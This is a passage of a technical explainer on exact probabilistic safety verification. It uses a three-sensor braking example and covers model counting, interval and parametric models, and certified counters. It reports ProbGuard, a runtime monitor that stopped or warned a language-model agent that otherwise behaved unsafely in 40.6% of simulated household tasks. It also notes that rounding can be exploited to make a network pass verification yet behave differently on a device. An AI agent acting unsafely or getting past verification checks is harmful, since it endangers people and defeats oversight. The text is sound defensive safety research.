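Weighted model counting can handle a known common cause exactly, as in the fog example, so the objection applies more to the choice of weights and variables than to compilation. But this requires knowing the common causes and their probabilities, which separate tests of each detector do not provide.

Testing sensors in pairs greatly narrows the range of possible violation probabilities. Suppose engineers find that the vehicle's sensors fail together exactly as often as independence predicts: 0.02 for A and B, 0.03 for A and C, and 0.06 for B and C. If t is the unknown probability that all three fail, the violation probability is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 − 2t. Since t must be between 0 and 0.02, the range shrinks from 0–0.3 to 0.07–0.11. The violation probability may therefore differ from 0.098, the value under full independence, even if every pair of sensors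 is independent. For very reliable sensors, joint failures may be too rare to measure with a practical number of tests.

Another option is to learn from recorded runs how events depend on one another. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of a run by a few true-or-false conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination follows another, turns the counts into a Markov chain, and uses PRISM to compute the probability of staying safe from each state. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

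In simulated household tasks, a language-model agent without a monitor behaved unsafely 40.6% of the time and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behavior to 2.6%, but also reduced task completion to 10.4%. Warnings at the same threshold were a better compromise, with 14.1% unsafe behavior and 47.7% of tasks completed. Looking up precomputed probabilities took less than 50 milliseconds per decision.

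In a driving simulator, the monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms in tests on safe runs when the threshold was 0.3. The warnings came as much as 15.8 seconds before a violation, but only 0.01 seconds before in one scenario. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of the tests on safe runs.

PRISM's answer is precise for the learned chain, but the chain is an estimate. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, whereas their formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. More runs would not correct a poor choice of conditions. For example, if the states do not record that a redaction tool has already missed a name in a file, the chain gives the tool the same chance of success on its second attempt as on any other file.

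## What can make an exact probability wrong?

The vehicle's violation probability of 0.098 depends on three failure rates, the assumption that the sensors fail independently, a braking rule and a definition of a violation. If any of these does not match the real vehicle, even a correct calculation gives a misleading number. The software that performs the calculation can also contain errors.

### The wrong distribution

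Marzari and colleagues interpret their violation rate as the probability of violating the property, but a deployed policy's inputs are rarely uniformly distributed. In the three-sensor example, the uniform share of 4/8 is about five times the violation probability. The uniform share can also be far too low. If a faulty rule failed to brake only when all three sensors fired, the share would be 1/8 but the violation probability would be 0.504.

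The remedy is to measure how often inputs occur in operation and use those frequencies as weights. Measured frequencies are never perfect, but the effect of an error is easy to bound. If no unsafe input is more than c times as likely as assumed, the violation probability is at most c times the computed value. If the assumed and true probabilities of every event differ by at most d, the computed violation probability is wrong by at most d. An error of 0.01 hardly matters when the result is 0.098, but it makes a result of one in a million meaningless.

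If an adversary picks the inputs, no fixed distribution applies, and only a proof that no unsafe input exists would help. A compiled diagram is still useful if the adversary has only partial control. Suppose the adversary can silence one sensor. The violation probability becomes 0.44 if that sensor is A, 0.37 if it is B and 0.28 if it is C, so the designer should plan for 0.44.

### Errors in the environment model

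Let f be the failure rate of sensor C. The vehicle fails to brake if A and B are both silent, which has probability 0.02, or if exactly one of them fires and C is silent, which has probability 0.26f. The risk is therefore 0.02 + 0.26f, which is 0.098 when f is 0.3 and 0.124 when f is 0.4. Measuring f to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 320 tests of the sensor, and to within 0.01 about 8,000.

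As Salmani and Derkinderen explain, a parametric Markov chain treats such unknown values as symbols, and solving it gives the risk as a formula. For the trip on the open road, the crash probability is 0.9v²/(0.1 + 0.9v²), where v is the probability of failing to brake. Raising f from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the crash probability by just over half, from 0.080 to 0.122, compared with about a quarter for a single decision. The increase is larger for the trip because a crash requires two failures in a row.

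An interval Markov model has a range of probabilities for each transition instead of a formula. Bacci and Parker used such ranges for a policy's choice of action, but the ranges can also describe an uncertain environment. The standard algorithm, robust value iteration, works backwards like ordinary value iteration but assumes the worst probabilities the ranges allow. In each state, it gives each next state its lowest probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest next states first, up to their upper limits.

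If engineers know each sensor's failure rate only to within 0.05, the probability of failing to brake is between 0.054 and 0.151. The crash probability for a trip is then between 0.025 and 0.171, a nearly sevenfold range.

Interval models can give bounds that are too pessimistic because they let the probabilities change from step to step. Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of heads followed by tails is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. An interval model allows 0.6 for heads on the first toss and 0.6 for tails on the second, so its upper bound is 0.36. A parametric model avoids this problem, but its formula can be too large to compute.

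Small errors also build up over long horizons. Suppose that, in every state, the model's probabilities for the next step are wrong by at most ε for any event. We can imagine the model and the real system running side by side and making different moves with probability at most ε at each step. They differ within h steps with probability at most hε, so the computed risk is wrong by at most hε. With ε = 0.001, this bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, which makes it useless. Keeping the bound below 0.01 over 1,000 steps would require ε to be below 0.00001.

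The bound is pessimistic, since errors can cancel out or affect only harmless states. But errors in one direction accumulate. If the true risk is 2 in 100,000 per step and the model uses 1 in 100,000, the computed risk over 10,000 independent steps is 9.5%, while the true risk is 18%.

### Verifying one network and deploying another

Compiling a binarized copy of a trained network gives an exact probability for the copy, which may be wrong for the original. Marzari and colleagues point out that a network's violations generally do not carry over to its binarized copy, or the other way round, which was one of their reasons for counting violations on the original network. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that analyzing an ordinary network can raise false alarms about a lower-precision version and miss violations in it.

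For example, suppose a trained neuron brakes when 1.0A + 0.5B + 0.3C ≥ 0.9, where A, B and C are sensors that equal 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise. Its binarized copy weights the sensors equally and brakes when at least two fire.

| Sensors that fire | Probability | Trained neuron | Binarized copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, only B, or only C | 0.044 | violation | violation |
| only A | 0.054 | brake | violation |
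| B and C | 0.056 | violation | brake |
| A and at least one other | 0.846 | brake | brake |

The trained neuron's violation probability is 0.100 and the copy's is 0.098, but more than half of each comes from patterns that the other handles correctly, so the close agreement is a coincidence. If sensor A's reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the trained neuron's violation probability rises to 0.300 and the copy's to only 0.174.

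The simplest remedy is to deploy the binarized network, even if it performs slightly worse. If the original network is deployed instead, its violation probability is at most the binarized copy's plus the probability that the two choose different actions. Sampling can estimate how often they differ. If they agree on three million random inputs, they differ with probability below one in a million, at 95% confidence. The combined bound then holds only with that confidence.

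Even without binarization, the network on the device may differ from the one engineers analyzed. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that an attacker can exploit this difference to build a network that passes verification but behaves differently on the device. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the device still rounds.

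*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. An input very close to the boundary may violate a property on one computer but not on another. The organizers now run every claimed counterexample on fixed reference software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that found the property to hold.

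Binarized networks largely avoid rounding problems, because each neuron only counts matches and compares the count with a whole number. They lose this advantage if the device computes batch normalization with rounded numbers instead of using the whole-number thresholds from the compiled formula.

Converting sensor readings into bits can cause a similar mismatch. If the device performs the same conversion, it is part of the policy and introduces no error, but the probabilities must describe the resulting bits. An engineer who tests sensor C at a detection threshold of 0.5 and deploys it at 0.6 has measured the wrong failure rate.

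### Errors in the software

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without supplying a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list 955 such cases for an unfinished prototype, 94 for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner, which solved 3,164 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 such cases for a tool that had two a year later.

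A false report of a violation is easy to detect by running the network on the claimed input, but a false proof of safety or a wrong count has no such quick test. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, point out that an exact counter returns a single number, which doesn't show whether the search went wrong. They also give examples of published counts that turned out to be wrong, including a 1996 count of the closed knight's tours of a chessboard that used binary decision diagrams and was corrected a year later.

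The remedy is to have the software produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, extended work from 2023 that does this for circuits from the compiler d4. Their checker confirms three things:

1. The circuit is decomposable and deterministic.
2. Every model of the formula is a model of the circuit.
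3. Every model of the circuit is a model of the formula.

If the checker accepts the proof, the count from the circuit is correct, even if d4 or the program that wrote the proof contains errors. Bryant and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that one version of their checker works correctly. This version also handles the weighted counts that violation probabilities require. Users still have to trust Lean and confirm that the checker read the right formula.

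The d4 compiler finished 123 of 180 competition formulas within 4,000 seconds, and Bryant and colleagues fully verified 111 of these. Producing and checking the proof typically took 12.5 times as long as compiling the formula, and up to 177 times. For seven more formulas, they proved only that every model of the circuit is a model of the formula, so the circuit's count may be too low. This is still useful if the formula describes safe outcomes, because a lower bound on their probability gives an upper bound on the risk.

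A checker can also have errors. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier system could accept a wrong circuit because one of its steps allowed new clauses that remove models. For example, x₁ ∨ x₃ has six models over three variables, but adding the clause x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ leaves only four. The earlier system could accept a circuit with only those four models as a circuit for x₁ ∨ x₃.

Bryant and colleagues also wrote a faster checker without a correctness proof. Fichte and Szeider found that this checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates because it handled fractions incorrectly. The verified checker gave the right count every time, although its proof relied on two unproved lemmas, a gap that Fichte and Szeider closed. By contrast, Bryant and colleagues ran d4 thousands of times without finding a wrong result.

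Fichte and Szeider's own program turns a count into a theorem in Lean. It succeeded on 96 of the same 180 formulas, and its checks took about a quarter as long as those of the earlier verified checker. It does not yet support weighted counts, so it cannot certify most violation probabilities.

These certificates start from a formula in conjunctive normal form, so a separate proof is needed to show that the formula describes the network. BDD4BNN does not produce such a formula. Fichte and Szeider wrote 983 lines of Lean to connect their formulas to Latin squares, which are much simpler to define than a trained policy.

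Even when the circuit is correct, rounding can also make the final result wrong. In *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, Bryant (2025) reports that 628 of 1,000 evaluations in ordinary double precision failed because some numbers were too large or too small to represent. In 209 of them, the result became zero. If that result were a violation probability, the policy would wrongly appear perfectly safe. Storing a larger exponent with each number avoids these failures. Bryant proves that, if no weight is negative, the result is then accurate to at least eight digits for formulas with up to ten million variables. With negative weights, interval or exact arithmetic may be necessary.

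### Risks missing from the safety property

The vehicle's safety property covers only failures to brake for an obstacle. Braking on an empty road can also cause an accident, but the probability of 0.098 does not include that risk. Suppose each sensor independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no obstacle.

| Braking rule | Fails to brake for an obstacle | Brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|
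| at least two sensors fire | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| at least one sensor fires | 0.006 | 0.143 |
| always brake | 0 | 1 |

A designer who looks only at the first risk would choose the useless third rule. Adding the second property fixes this example, and the same diagram gives both probabilities with different weights. But there is no general method for finding every missing property, and a proof about the existing ones does not show what is missing. Likewise, Fichte and Szeider note that their proofs would not expose a mistake in their definitions of models and counts, so they also tested their checker on more than 12 million small certificates, many of them deliberately altered. Designers can similarly test a safety property by checking whether it classifies known accidents and near misses as violations.

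### Are explicit assumptions an advantage?

Exact methods require explicit assumptions, which are easier to criticize and correct. An engineer who learns that sensor C fails 40% of the time can update the risk to 0.124 at once. By contrast, it may be unclear how much fog a thousand test drives included or whether their result applies to another city.

A precise prediction can also be proved wrong. The model predicts that the vehicle will fail to brake for about 98 of 1,000 obstacles, with a standard deviation of about 9. If it fails to brake for 150, something in the model is almost certainly wrong.

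The argument for real test drives is that they include hazards nobody thought to model, such as mud covering all three sensors. An exact probability leaves these out, and its precision can make it look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion per trip, but there is a 1% chance that it omits something important and the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. This is 100,000 times the computed figure, and a more accurate calculation with the same model would not reduce it.

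Stating assumptions therefore helps most when someone tests them. No practical number of trips can confirm a risk of one in a billion directly, but a few thousand sensor tests can show whether the failure rates are right and whether two sensors tend to fail together.
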